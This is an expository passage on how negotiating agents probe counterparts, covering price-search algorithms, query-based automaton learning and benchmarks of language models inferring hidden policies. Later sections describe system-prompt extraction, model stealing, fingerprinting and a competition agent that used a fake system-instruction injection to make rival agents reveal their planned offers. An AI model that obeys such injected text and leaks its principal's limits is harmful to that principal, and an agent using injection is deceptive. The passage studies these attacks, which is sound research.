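Kleinberg and Leighton's algorithm raises the price in steps that are small compared with the remaining range. After a sale at 50 cents, it tries 75 and is refused. It returns to 50 and climbs in steps of 6.25 cents, selling at 56.25, 62.5 and 68.75. The range is now 6.25 cents wide, so the step shrinks to about 0.4 cents, and the next refusal comes at 70.3. Another round of even smaller steps ends in a third refusal, after which the seller keeps the last accepted price. Its regret is about €2.60, because it makes many sales at slightly low prices and loses only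 three.

The step sizes are 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) gives a short proof that this works. For each step size there is at most one refusal, which costs at most 1. If the range is at most $w$ wide and the step is $w^2$, the seller makes at most $1/w$ sales before the range runs out and loses at most $w$ on each, so the sales also cost at most 1 in total. Each step size therefore adds at most 2 to the regret. The steps shrink so fast that the seller needs only about $\log \log T$ sizes before the remaining error no longer matters.

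A buyer learning a seller's limit has the reverse problem, since bidding slightly too high costs little but bidding slightly too low loses the deal. The buyer should therefore come down from a price the seller accepts, as the agent does when it tries €50 after €60. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) applies the same method to a seller facing several buyers at once and again gets a total regret that grows like $\log \log T$. There, a price is too low if two or more buyers accept it, because the item may not go to the buyer who values it most.

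When each buyer's value is a fresh random draw, the seller learns little about the next buyer from one refusal, so it has to post the same price many times to estimate the average revenue at that price. After $n$ buyers, the estimate is still off by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $T$ buyers in total, the seller can't distinguish two prices whose average revenues differ by less than about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and choosing the wrong one for all $T$ buyers costs it about $\sqrt{T}$ in revenue. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) proves that when each buyer has one of $K$ values, worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$, even if the seller knows all $K$ values and lacks only their frequencies.

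Against an adversary, the seller can limit itself to $K$ evenly spaced prices. Rounding down to one of these prices costs at most $1/K$ per buyer, or $T/K$ in all. Finding the best of them costs about $\sqrt{TK}$ with Exp3, an algorithm that picks prices at random and favours those that have earned more. The two costs are equal when $K$ is $T^{1/3}$, about 22 prices for 10,000 buyers, and each is then $T^{2/3}$. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (2011) notes that Kleinberg and Leighton also proved a nearly matching lower bound, so no pricing rule could do much better.

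Even this adversary chooses only the buyers' values, and each buyer still accepts any price at or below its value. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, by Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, buyers may instead refuse such a price today to get a lower one later.

### Choosing the most informative question

Prices lie on a line, so an agent can search them in order. Questions in words do not, and an agent that can ask a seller anything needs another way to compare them. Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics, scores each possible question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, $H$, which is zero when the answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. For an unknown $\theta$, the expected information gain of a question $x$ with answer $y$ is

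$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(y; x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta; x)]\big]$$

The first term measures how unsure the agent is of the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew $\theta$. A good question has an answer that the agent finds hard to predict now but would find easy to predict if it knew $\theta$.

A bid of €50 or €60 for the grinder splits the seller's five possible limits two against three, so the reply gives 0.97 bits of information. A bid of €40 or €70 splits them one against four, and the reply gives 0.72 bits. The reply to a bid of €80 gives none, since the seller is sure to accept. If sellers turned down 40% of profitable offers, the reply to €60 would give only 0.36 bits, because a refusal could also come from a seller who would have profited from the sale.

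The number of bits a reply provides is a poor guide to how much money it is worth, though. Bids of €40 and €70 are equally informative, but for a second purchase the reply to the €40 bid is worth €6 and the reply to the €70 bid only €4. The formula also ignores what the bid itself earns or loses.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models. Its program prompts the model for a varied list of hypotheses and discards any that contradict earlier answers. The model then proposes questions and estimates the likely answers under each remaining hypothesis, and the program asks the question with the highest expected gain. In one example, a guessing game, the player already knows that a celebrity is male and was born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" scores $0.97 - 0.17 = 0.80$ bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death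 metal scores only $0.89 - 0.88 = 0.01$, because the answer, though nearly as hard to predict, would stay that way even if the player knew who the celebrity was.

The main test was 20 Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets, and six models from 2024. Compared with simply telling the model to ask an informative question, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on animals:

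| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals identified |
|---|---|
| Told to ask an informative question | 45% |
| Picked the most even split of the hypotheses | 83% |
| Full method | 93% |
| Full method, but the model judges which question is best | 70% |
| Full method, but without discarding contradicted hypotheses | 25% |

The last row matters most for a negotiating agent. Without the filter, the model kept proposing animals that earlier answers had ruled out, and choosing questions carefully could not make up for inaccurate beliefs.

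Choudhury and colleagues also had models infer people's taste in films, where answers are less clear-cut, from five multiple-choice questions. The full method still helped, but choosing questions only by how unpredictable their answers were did no better than plain prompting. In both tasks, the answering model cooperated and no question had a greater downside than another. A dealer may dodge a question or resent it, so a negotiating agent has to weigh the information it could gain against the risk of asking.

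### Probes that cannot be undone

The calculations for the grinder assumed that the seller would stay after refusing a bid. If a single bid below the seller's limit makes it leave for good, the agent's best plan for buying ten grinders is to pick €60 or €70 and bid that every time, for an average gain of €240. This is exactly ten times the average gain from a single purchase, so the agent no longer benefits from learning.

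Even a small risk that the seller will leave can make a probe unprofitable. In the step from €50 to €40 with eight purchases left, the agent was equally likely to gain €80 or lose €50. If the seller leaves with probability $h$ after a refusal, the expected loss from a refusal grows to $50 + 350h$, because seven later purchases worth €50 each are also at risk. The probe loses money on average once $h$ exceeds about 9%.

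A probe can hurt the agent that makes it because it may change the counterpart as well as reveal it, whereas information alone can't hurt an agent that is free to ignore it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The counterpart has cooperated so far, and it either always cooperates or plays "grim trigger", cooperating until the first betrayal and then betraying forever.

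Betrayal is the only way to tell an unconditional cooperator from grim trigger. Over ten rounds, an agent that betrays from the start scores 50 against the unconditional cooperator and 14 against grim trigger, while one that betrays only in the last round scores 32 against either. Betraying from the start therefore has the higher expected score only if the counterpart is more likely than not to be the unconditional cooperator. The threshold is also one half over a hundred rounds, because more rounds increase the possible gain and loss in the same proportion. With the grinder seller, more rounds make a probe more attractive because one lost sale can lead to many better ones.

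An agent that explores by occasionally making a random move will eventually defect against grim trigger without weighing the consequences. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, proposed an agent that looks ahead. It keeps a distribution over several opponent models and judges each move by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge. It can therefore foresee the lost cooperation before it defects, provided that grim trigger is among the models it considers.

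Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built the same trade-off into a Bayesian learner. The value of a move is its expected payoff, including its effect on how the other agents will behave later, plus the value of what the learner finds out from it. They argue that the trade-off matters even when the agents want the same thing. In one of their games, two agents each get 10 if they both choose the same one of two good options, but incur a penalty if they pick different ones. A third option gives them 2 if both choose it, with no risk of the penalty. Some earlier learning methods kept trying for the 10 however large the penalty was. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier object that a learner that values early rewards more than late ones may never make up the losses from those attempts.

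### Losing orders in the futures market

*Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012) provides evidence that real traders pay for this kind of information. It studies E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares. The market is anonymous, but the US futures regulator's records identify the account behind every order, and Clark-Joseph used the records from 17 September to 1 November 2010. He classed 30 of the 41,778 accounts that traded as high-frequency traders, and these took part in 46.7% of the trading volume.

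An aggressive order, which trades at once against an order already waiting in the market, costs half the gap between the best buying and selling prices plus fees, or about $6.40 per contract. It makes money only if the price then moves by more than that in the trader's favour. Eight of the 30 traders studied made money on their aggressive orders overall and did better than ordinary traders' orders placed at about the same time. All eight lost money on their smallest aggressive orders. Their single-contract orders gained about $3.80 per contract before costs, and their larger orders about $7.65. On orders of up to 20 contracts, each trader lost around $7,150 a day, or 7.2% of an average day's profit.

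Clark-Joseph explains the small orders as tests of how the market would respond. In this market, traders can easily predict whether the next aggressive orders will be purchases or sales, since about 75% go in the same direction as the one before, but the effect on price is hard to predict because it depends on whether other traders refill the supply of waiting orders after a trade or withdraw more of it. A small purchase shows which they are doing, and if supply shrinks, the trader can buy a larger amount before the coming demand pushes the price up.

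His model gives the condition for such a test to pay. Let $N$ be the largest order the trader can place afterwards, $v$ the chance of predictable demand, $u$ the chance that supply is in the state where demand moves the price, and $\alpha$ the trading cost per contract. Measure costs and price moves in ticks, the smallest price change, worth $12.50. When $\alpha$ is greater than $u$, so that trading blindly would lose money, a test with one contract pays if

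$$N v u (1 - \alpha) > \alpha$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.51$, $v = 0.5$ and $u = 0.4$, the test is worth making if the trader can follow it with at least six contracts. As in the grinder example, the condition compares a small, certain loss now with the benefit of a better decision on something larger later.

The trader could watch other people's orders for free, but it would learn less from them. If someone else buys and supply then shrinks, the same news may have caused both. If the trader buys only to test the market, it can rule out that explanation because it knows that news didn't prompt its order.

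If the small orders are tests, the market's response to one should help explain the later profits of the trader who placed it, but not anyone else's. Clark-Joseph checked this and found that the responses did help explain the eight traders' later profits, with little or no effect for others. For the same public price forecast, the eight also placed larger orders when the response to their last small order had been favourable.

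The measured effect on profits was small, less than a cent per contract. The extra profit traced directly to the responses covered 33% of the losses on single-contract orders, and only 4% to 11% when larger orders were also counted as tests. These figures leave out the bad trades that a test helps a trader avoid. A simulation that included them compared a simple trading rule with and without the information from orders of up to ten contracts. The gains exceeded the cost of the tests by about 15%, and by more than a third when the rule required a very strong response. The simulation is generous, however, because it pools the private information of all eight traders, which no single trader had.

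The records show the orders but not the programs that placed them, so we can only infer the purpose of the small orders from the pattern. Clark-Joseph did rule out one alternative explanation, that the traders were only reducing unwanted holdings. More than half of the small orders moved a trader further from a neutral position, and the smallest of those lost money too.

### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in its antitrust case against Amazon that the company used a pricing system called Project Nessie to test whether rivals' pricing algorithms would follow a price rise, and kept the higher price when they did. Amazon rejects this account. It says Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the project years ago because it didn't work as intended.

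No trial has tested either version. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree over whether to keep a late March 2027 trial date. A California judge has called the planned January start of a separate case unrealistic, and delaying it could push back the other trials against Amazon that year.

Testing whether a rival will follow a price rise can be cheap, because a shop can reverse the rise. Imagine an online shop that sells 100 kettles a day at a profit of €4 each. It raises the price by €1 for a day and sells only 60, so it earns €300 instead of €400. If the rival's algorithm doesn't follow, the shop restores the old price and has lost €100. If the rival does follow, customers of both shops pay the extra euro, and the shop sells 95 kettles a day at a profit of €5 each, earning an extra €75 a day. Over the remaining 29 days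 of a month that comes to €2,175, so the test pays if the rival follows more than about 5% of the time.

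## Can an agent recover a counterpart's policy, model or instructions?

The probes described so far each aimed at a single fact, such as a seller's limit or whether a rival would follow a price rise. An agent that recovered the counterpart's whole policy could predict its reply to any sequence of moves. An agent could also try to identify the language model that runs the counterpart, or to obtain the instructions from the counterpart's principal.

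### Learning a policy as a finite automaton

The theory of this task is clearest for a simple counterpart with a memory, the finite automaton. An automaton is in one of a fixed number of states at any time. Its current state and the move it receives determine its next state, and its answer depends only on the state it is in. Formally, it consists of a set of possible moves $\Sigma$, a set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, a function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and move, and a set $F$ of states in which it answers yes.

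Suppose a coffee roaster's selling agent offers the café a discount after three large orders. A fourth large order uses the discount and restarts the count. Small orders don't affect the count. The agent is an automaton with four states, one for each number of large orders from zero to three, but the café doesn't know that.

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that recovers any such automaton using two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton's answer after a given sequence of moves is yes. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis to a "teacher", which either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the hypothesis gives the wrong answer.

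L\* has no direct access to the states, so it distinguishes them by the answers that follow. It treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same answers after every follow-up tried so far. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, works through an automaton with the same structure as the loyalty scheme.

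The learner first guesses that the agent has one state and never offers a discount. The teacher returns a counterexample, three large orders. The learner then looks for the point where its hypothesis goes wrong. After one large order, two more earn the discount, but two large orders from the start do not, so the first order must have changed the state. The learner adds a second state, and "two more large orders" joins its list of follow-ups. The same counterexample refutes the next hypothesis and leads to a third state. Membership queries then turn up a fourth, and the third hypothesis is correct. By then the learner has these answers:

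| Large orders so far | Discount now? | After one more large order? | After two more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Every row is different, so the four states are distinct. For an automaton with $m$ states and a longest counterexample of length $n$, L\* needs at most $m$ equivalence queries and about $m^2(1 + |\Sigma|) + m \log_2 n$ membership queries. For the loyalty scheme, that is at most 4 equivalence queries and about 54 membership queries. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the algorithm works.

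A café dealing with a real roaster can't fully use either membership or equivalence queries. Each membership query starts from a fresh counterpart, which might require a new customer account. An equivalence query would need the roaster to check the café's theory of its behaviour and point out any mistake, which no seller will do. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) says that, in practice, learners replace membership queries with tests on the system. They approximate equivalence queries through systematic testing.

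Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, worked out how many random tests can stand in for the teacher. To check its $i$-th hypothesis, the learner draws

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

random sequences and accepts the hypothesis if it predicts all the answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that means 369 tests for the first hypothesis and 508 for the third. The learner can then be 95% sure that the hypothesis it accepts is wrong on less than 1% of sequences drawn in the same way. The guarantee doesn't extend to a rare sequence, however much money that sequence is worth.

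Without a teacher, the learner can never be certain that its model is right. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) describes Edward Moore's 1956 proof that no finite set of observations determines a black box's full table of responses, because a larger machine could always have produced the same record. A roaster's agent that has followed the loyalty scheme for 100 orders may be built to drop it at order 101. If the learner knows the number of states, membership queries alone are enough in principle, as *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) notes, but in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of states.

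### The combination lock

Suppose a seller's agent grants a discount only after one exact sequence of ten offers. At each step the buyer can repeat or raise its last offer, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences. The seller replies the same way to every sequence, except at the last step of the right one, so a failed attempt rules out only that sequence.

Angluin proves that no better method exists by imagining an adversary that has not chosen a combination in advance. The adversary answers no to every attempt as long as more than one sequence remains untried, and its answers are always consistent with any untried sequence being the combination. In the worst case, then, a buyer needs $2^k - 1$ attempts to identify a combination of $k$ offers.

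L\* would open this lock almost at once if it had its teacher. The algorithm's first hypothesis would be that the seller never gives a discount, and the teacher could only refute that by supplying a sequence that earns one, which is the combination. Random tests are a poor replacement, since 369 random sequences of ten offers would include the right one only about 30% of the time.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable bound in a theoretical appendix to *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*. They state that a learner can identify an opponent that is an automaton with $S$ states and $|A|$ possible moves using on the order of $S \cdot |A|$ membership queries. The lock is such an automaton, with $k + 2$ states, one for each number of correct offers from zero to $k$ and one for a failed attempt.

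| Offers in the combination | States | States × moves | Attempts needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 14 | 31 |
| 10 | 12 | 24 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 22 | 44 | 1,048,575 |

The third column grows steadily while the fourth doubles with every extra offer, so the bound can't hold for all automata. The bound is reasonable for a counterpart whose replies show which state it is in. If the seller became friendlier after each correct offer, the buyer could work out the combination one offer at a time and would fail at most ten times before getting a discount that requires ten correct offers.

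If the seller looks only at the last ten offers, the buyer can overlap its attempts instead of starting again after each one, but it still needs 1,033 offers to try every possible sequence of ten.

Few sellers bargain like this, although a discount code works this way. Ordinary policies have regularities that a learner can use. For example, a dealer that accepts €700 will nearly always accept €710. The lock shows that no method is guaranteed to recover every policy, but experiments are needed to find out how hard typical policies are to recover.

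### Recovering hidden programs from their play

The most direct experiment so far is a benchmark by Rahmani and colleagues, in which language models try to reconstruct hidden game-playing programs. The benchmark has 75 target programs, 15 for each of five games: poker, BattleSnake, Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble. Language models wrote these programs for an earlier programming contest, and Rahmani and colleagues chose the strongest from a varied pool. The longest have more than 400 lines of code.

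A learner gets five rounds per target. In each round it receives records of 20 games that the target played against other programs, plus a list of positions where the learner's reconstruction of the target would have moved differently. It can also write up to five probes, which are opponent programs, and see how the target plays against them. In BattleSnake, where snakes compete for food on a grid, GPT-5 wrote an opponent that followed a fixed order of safe moves, so that the target's preferences would stand out. GPT-5 concluded that the target rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and breaks ties by moving vertically.

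To score a reconstruction $\hat{\pi}$, the benchmark replays positions $s_t$ from the target's games and compares the two programs' moves:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(\hat{\pi}(s_t), \pi^*(s_t)\big), \qquad \Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the target, and $d$ runs from 0 for identical moves to 1 for completely different moves. In poker, betting 90 chips when the target bets 100 is a small error, while folding counts as 1. $D_0$ is the distance of the simple program that every learner starts with, and $D_{\min}$ is the smallest distance the learner reached in any round. $\Delta$ is the share of $D_0$ that the learner eliminated.

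On average, the twelve models closed between 34% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 72% (GPT-5) of the distance. Complete recovery was rare; GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort essentially matched only 7 of the 75 targets. At high effort in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, it closed 83% of the distance, so tools and thinking time matter as well as the model. Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, closed about half the distance for six cents a target. Strong players were no harder to copy than weak ones.

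These averages somewhat overstate performance because they use each learner's best round. Depending on the model, the final version was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the targets.

#### How much the probes added

Rahmani and colleagues compared learning with and without probes for four of the models in all five games. They report that probes helped in 16 of the 20 model-game pairs, but their published distances show an improvement in at most 15. The average gain was only 0.013 on the scale from 0 to 1. Given a spread of 0.046 across the pairs, that is little more than one standard error above zero.

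DeepSeek v4 Pro improved the most, with its average distance falling from 0.26 to 0.20. GPT-5's fell by 0.013, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B did not improve on average. GPT-5.4-mini did worse with probes in BattleSnake, where its distance rose from 0.21 to 0.32.

The gains were small partly because the learners could already watch 100 recorded games, against many different opponents, over five rounds without writing any probes. The café has no comparable record of the espresso dealer, so a well-chosen probe might help it more than probes helped the learners.

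The other reason is that good probes are hard to write. Some probes crashed, and the weaker models often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Yin and colleagues saw a similar weakness in 19 models from 2024 and 2025, which had to work out hidden rules by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. One task used a cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed substitute. A single message containing the whole alphabet would reveal the cipher, but leading models commonly used up their 10 or 20 turns testing one character at a time.

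Yin and colleagues also had models play one practice game against a hidden opponent and then try to beat it. Against an opponent that repeated a cycle of seven moves, the best model earned 93% of the highest possible score. Against a card player whose strategy changed with the state of the game, it earned 35%. Students who tried four of the harder opponents averaged 65%. Those models are more than a year old. The models in the later benchmark plan their experiments better, but the benefit of probing still depended heavily on the model.

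#### Playing against a target with its recovered code

An imperfect copy can still be useful. Rahmani and colleagues asked five models to write a program to beat a target. Depending on the condition, a model knew only the rules of the game, had the recovered code, or had the target's real code. The tournament used 20 targets from four games and included about 81,000 simulated games.

All five models won more often with the recovered code than without it, and more often still with the real code. The models that did worst without any information gained the most. Knowing the code gave strong models an early advantage, but it faded over the five rounds as they learned to beat the target by playing it. Knowing a counterpart's policy is therefore most useful to an agent that can't learn from repeated losses, such as a buyer with only one negotiation.

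The tournament used the five best-recovered targets in each game, so it doesn't show that a poor reconstruction would help.

The benchmark's biggest limitation is that its targets never changed. They didn't learn between games, hide their strategy or react to being probed. A selling agent, however, might notice that a buyer's offers make no commercial sense and change its replies. Even with a fixed target, different programs can produce nearly the same moves, so the learner may recover one that behaves differently from the target in positions that never came up.

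### Copying a model through its answers

Security researchers study a closely related problem called model extraction, in which an attacker targets a machine-learning model that a company rents out online. The attacker can send the model any input for a small fee. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed how much an attacker can learn from such access.

Their simplest attack is ordinary algebra. Many commercial models of the time were logistic regressions, which compute a probability $P$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$ by the formula

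$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

The formula has $d + 1$ unknown numbers. If the service returns the exact probability, each query gives one linear equation, so $d + 1$ suitable queries recover the whole model.

If the espresso dealer's agent used such a formula to decide on bids and also reported its probability of accepting, three answers would be enough to reveal its complete rule for trading price against time. Suppose it gives 50% for €700 and 73% for €750, both with immediate collection, and 27% for €700 with collection a week later. On the left-hand side of the formula, these are 0, 1 and −1. An extra €50 raises the score by one and a week's delay lowers it by one, so the café knows that the agent treats a week's delay as equivalent to a €50 lower price.

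A real seller would only say yes or no, so the café would need many more queries to get the same information. It would have to estimate each probability from repeated answers, or search for the bids at which the seller's answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction is still possible without the probabilities but takes many more queries.

Large language models have far too many parameters for an attacker to solve for all of them, but Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of $h$ numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for each of the tens of thousands of word pieces it could write next. The resulting lists of scores therefore all lie in a space with only $h$ dimensions. An attacker that collects more than $h$ of these lists can work out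 $h$ and recover the layer, up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this to two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20, and found that $h$ was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The attack relied on details of the scores that the service exposed, and OpenAI and Google later restricted access to those details.

Copying a counterpart's behaviour is more useful to a negotiator than recovering the last layer of its model, which would be of little help in buying an espresso machine. An agent can copy behaviour by training or writing a second program that gives the same answers as the counterpart. The learners in the benchmark of game-playing programs also did this.

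#### When each query is a move

Extraction attacks usually rely on unrestricted querying at a fraction of a cent per query, which a live negotiation doesn't allow. If each unusual offer carries a 5% chance that the seller will end the talks, the agent has a 63% chance of getting through nine such offers, enough for the €300 price search described earlier. Its chance of getting through 100 is 0.6%.

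Some of the methods still apply. The agent can save its queries for cases where its possible models of the counterpart predict different replies, and it can stop once it can predict the replies that matter for its own deal. The café, for example, doesn't need to know how the dealer's agent would respond to an order for 50 machines.

How hard a counterpart is to copy also depends on how it deals with customers. If a shop's selling agent talks to anyone who opens a chat window, keeps no record of them afterwards and quotes prices without obligation, a buyer can open a hundred chats and buy nothing, which allows querying almost without limit. Several buyers could also pool their records. A dealer's agent that handles one negotiation at a time, with an identified customer and binding offers, is much harder to copy.

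### Identifying the model and rehearsing against it

An agent that can't copy its counterpart may still find out which language model it runs on. Models differ in how they describe themselves, which requests they decline and how they phrase a refusal. Dario Pasquini and colleagues (2024) used these differences in *LLMmap*, a tool that sends a few chosen questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier. With eight questions, it correctly identified which of 42 model versions an application used more than 95% of the time, even when the application had its own hidden instructions.

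Questions like these look odd in a negotiation. A less conspicuous method is to study what the counterpart writes anyway. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text, and it was right 97% of the time. A short message such as "I can do €850" gives the classifier much less to work with. Both methods also need samples of each new model's output before they can recognise it.

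Once the café's agent knows which model the dealer uses, it can rent the same one, have it play an espresso dealer, and bargain with it as often as it likes. No real dealer sees these rehearsals, and a failed one costs only the price of running the model. The agent can therefore do part of its probing in rehearsal instead of in live negotiations.

Rehearsal helps with the main weakness of Bayesian learning, which is that the buyer has to guess the conditional probabilities. In the espresso example, these were the chances that a seller with an €800 or a €600 limit would answer a low bid with €850. With a copy, the buyer can measure them. The buyer tells the copy that its limit is €800, makes the same bid in 100 separate conversations and counts the answers, then repeats this with a limit of €600. If the copy answers €850 equally often in both cases, the buyer learns before the real talks begin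 that this probe won't help it tell the two limits apart.

The agent can also practise whole strategies against a copy, as Wang and colleagues did with an automated search against a fixed target. This works best when a model's bargaining style is stable across negotiations.

However, the copy lacks the instructions the dealer gave its agent, and perhaps also a stock list or a record of earlier customers. If the dealer has told its agent never to go below €850 in the first five rounds, the measured rates will be worthless. Even two copies of one model may behave differently. In *Model Equality Testing*, Irena Gao and colleagues (2024) compared 31 commercial services with the original versions of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave measurably different outputs. The café should therefore treat its rehearsals as a first estimate and check it against the dealer's replies.

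### Getting an agent to disclose its instructions

A counterpart's instructions are often in its system prompt, and the most direct way to obtain them is to get the model to repeat them. Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito (2024) tested this systematically in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. Simple written requests recovered the hidden prompts of many models with high probability, including some models told to keep them secret.

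A model may also make up a prompt that looks real. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by asking for the prompt in several ways and comparing the replies, since separately invented prompts are unlikely to match. A buyer needs the same caution when the dealer's agent "admits" to a limit of €700, because the agent may have made up the figure or be bluffing.

The attack works because a language model receives its principal's orders and its counterpart's messages as one stream of text. It has learned to give the orders priority, but nothing in the text enforces that priority. Prompt injection exploits this by making a message from the other side look like an instruction from someone with authority. A negotiator doesn't need the exact prompt, because the reservation price or the planned final offer is enough.

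#### The MIT negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a large competition that shows how useful this can be. Participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a table or chair. The organisers scored the agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, how satisfied the counterpart was afterwards, and how quickly they finished.

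GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. When they reached a deal over a contract with several terms, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents claimed more within a deal, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations were more likely to end without agreement. These are correlations, and participants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

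Warm agents also asked more questions, although an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of the competition's negotiations had linked direct questions to dominant agents instead. Asking questions was associated with reaching deals and with higher value, which fits the idea that an ordinary question is an easy way to probe a counterpart. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned by listening to get more out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving its counterparts satisfied.

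The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, began with a prompt injection. It sent a message that posed as a system instruction and asked the other agent to list the offers it planned to make, including its last one. Many bids might have revealed the same thing, but the injection took one message and no concession. Whenever the counterpart then proposed terms worse than those it had already disclosed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept them, a response to poor offers that the negotiation author Chris Voss recommends.

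Inject+Voss did not win the competition. It was in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction, which counted towards the final ranking. A buyer who won't deal with the seller again might not care whether the seller's software agent is satisfied, so the scoring may understate how attractive the tactic is.

The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to prepare thoroughly before each negotiation. It wrote out its reasoning about its aims, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and its author added safeguards to keep counterparts from extracting that reasoning. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues place it in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction.

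The competition made injection easier than it might be in an open market. All the agents ran on one model with the same settings, and participants could test their agents in a practice environment before submitting them. The participant who wrote Inject+Voss, an employee of a company that sells AI negotiation systems, therefore did not have to identify any opponent's model. A message that worked in the practice environment had a good chance of working on every opponent in the competition.

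## How well do language models read their counterparts?

An agent with no copy of its counterpart and no leaked instructions can learn about it only from its offers and messages. To measure how well a language model uses them, a tester has to know the counterpart's private facts. Having two language models negotiate with each other is a poor test, because when one does badly, it may have misread the other, or the other may have behaved erratically. Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of a type appeared at the start, avoid this problem in TERMS-Bench by making the counterpart a simple program whose private facts and policy the tester knows.

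### A counterpart with known secrets

The program bargains over a single price. At the start it draws a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It never accepts a price worse than its reservation price. The chance that it accepts a better one rises with the quality of the offer, the program's urgency and the nearness of the deadline.

When the program is a seller with limit $r$ and wants to make a counteroffer, its next price is roughly

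$$p_k = p_{k-1} - \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - r) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the remaining distance that the seller gives up, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error. This share is larger for urgent or conciliatory sellers and smaller for aggressive ones, and it also depends on how much the buyer has been conceding.

Suppose the espresso dealer's agent worked like this, with a limit of €600 and a $\lambda$ of 0.2. After asking €850, it would ask €800 and then €760. A buyer that knew the formula could calculate the limit from these prices. The second cut is 80% as large as the first, so $\lambda$ must be 0.2. The first cut of €50 was then a fifth of the distance to the limit, so the limit is €250 below €850, or €600. The prices therefore contain information about the limit, although the models in the test don't know the formula, and the random errors and changing $\lambda$ obscure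 the pattern.

The program also sends messages. After choosing a move, it draws a tone and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing), and GPT-5.2 writes a message to match. Neither this message nor anything the tested model writes changes the price, so a clever argument cannot get a better deal. A direct question can reveal only what the tone and posture already convey. This setup separates reading a counterpart from persuading it, but leaves out much of what happens when two language models talk.

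Zhang and colleagues built six versions of the program:

| Version | What mainly drives its prices | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its private type | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Its private type | Little |
| Expressive | The other side's recent moves | Its stance |
| Strategic | The other side's recent moves | Little |
| Stochastic | Its type and moves, with a lot of noise | Little |
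| Adversarial | Hard bargaining | Pressure |

Each version appears in three settings. In the first, some price suits both sides. In the second, some price still suits both, but the program is more urgent than usual. In the third, no price suits both, so the right result is no deal. Each model played 100 negotiations for every combination, 1,800 in total, half as buyer and half as seller. All 13 models faced the same 1,800 counterparts and had to state in every round what they believed about the counterpart's type.

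### Closing a deal and getting a good price

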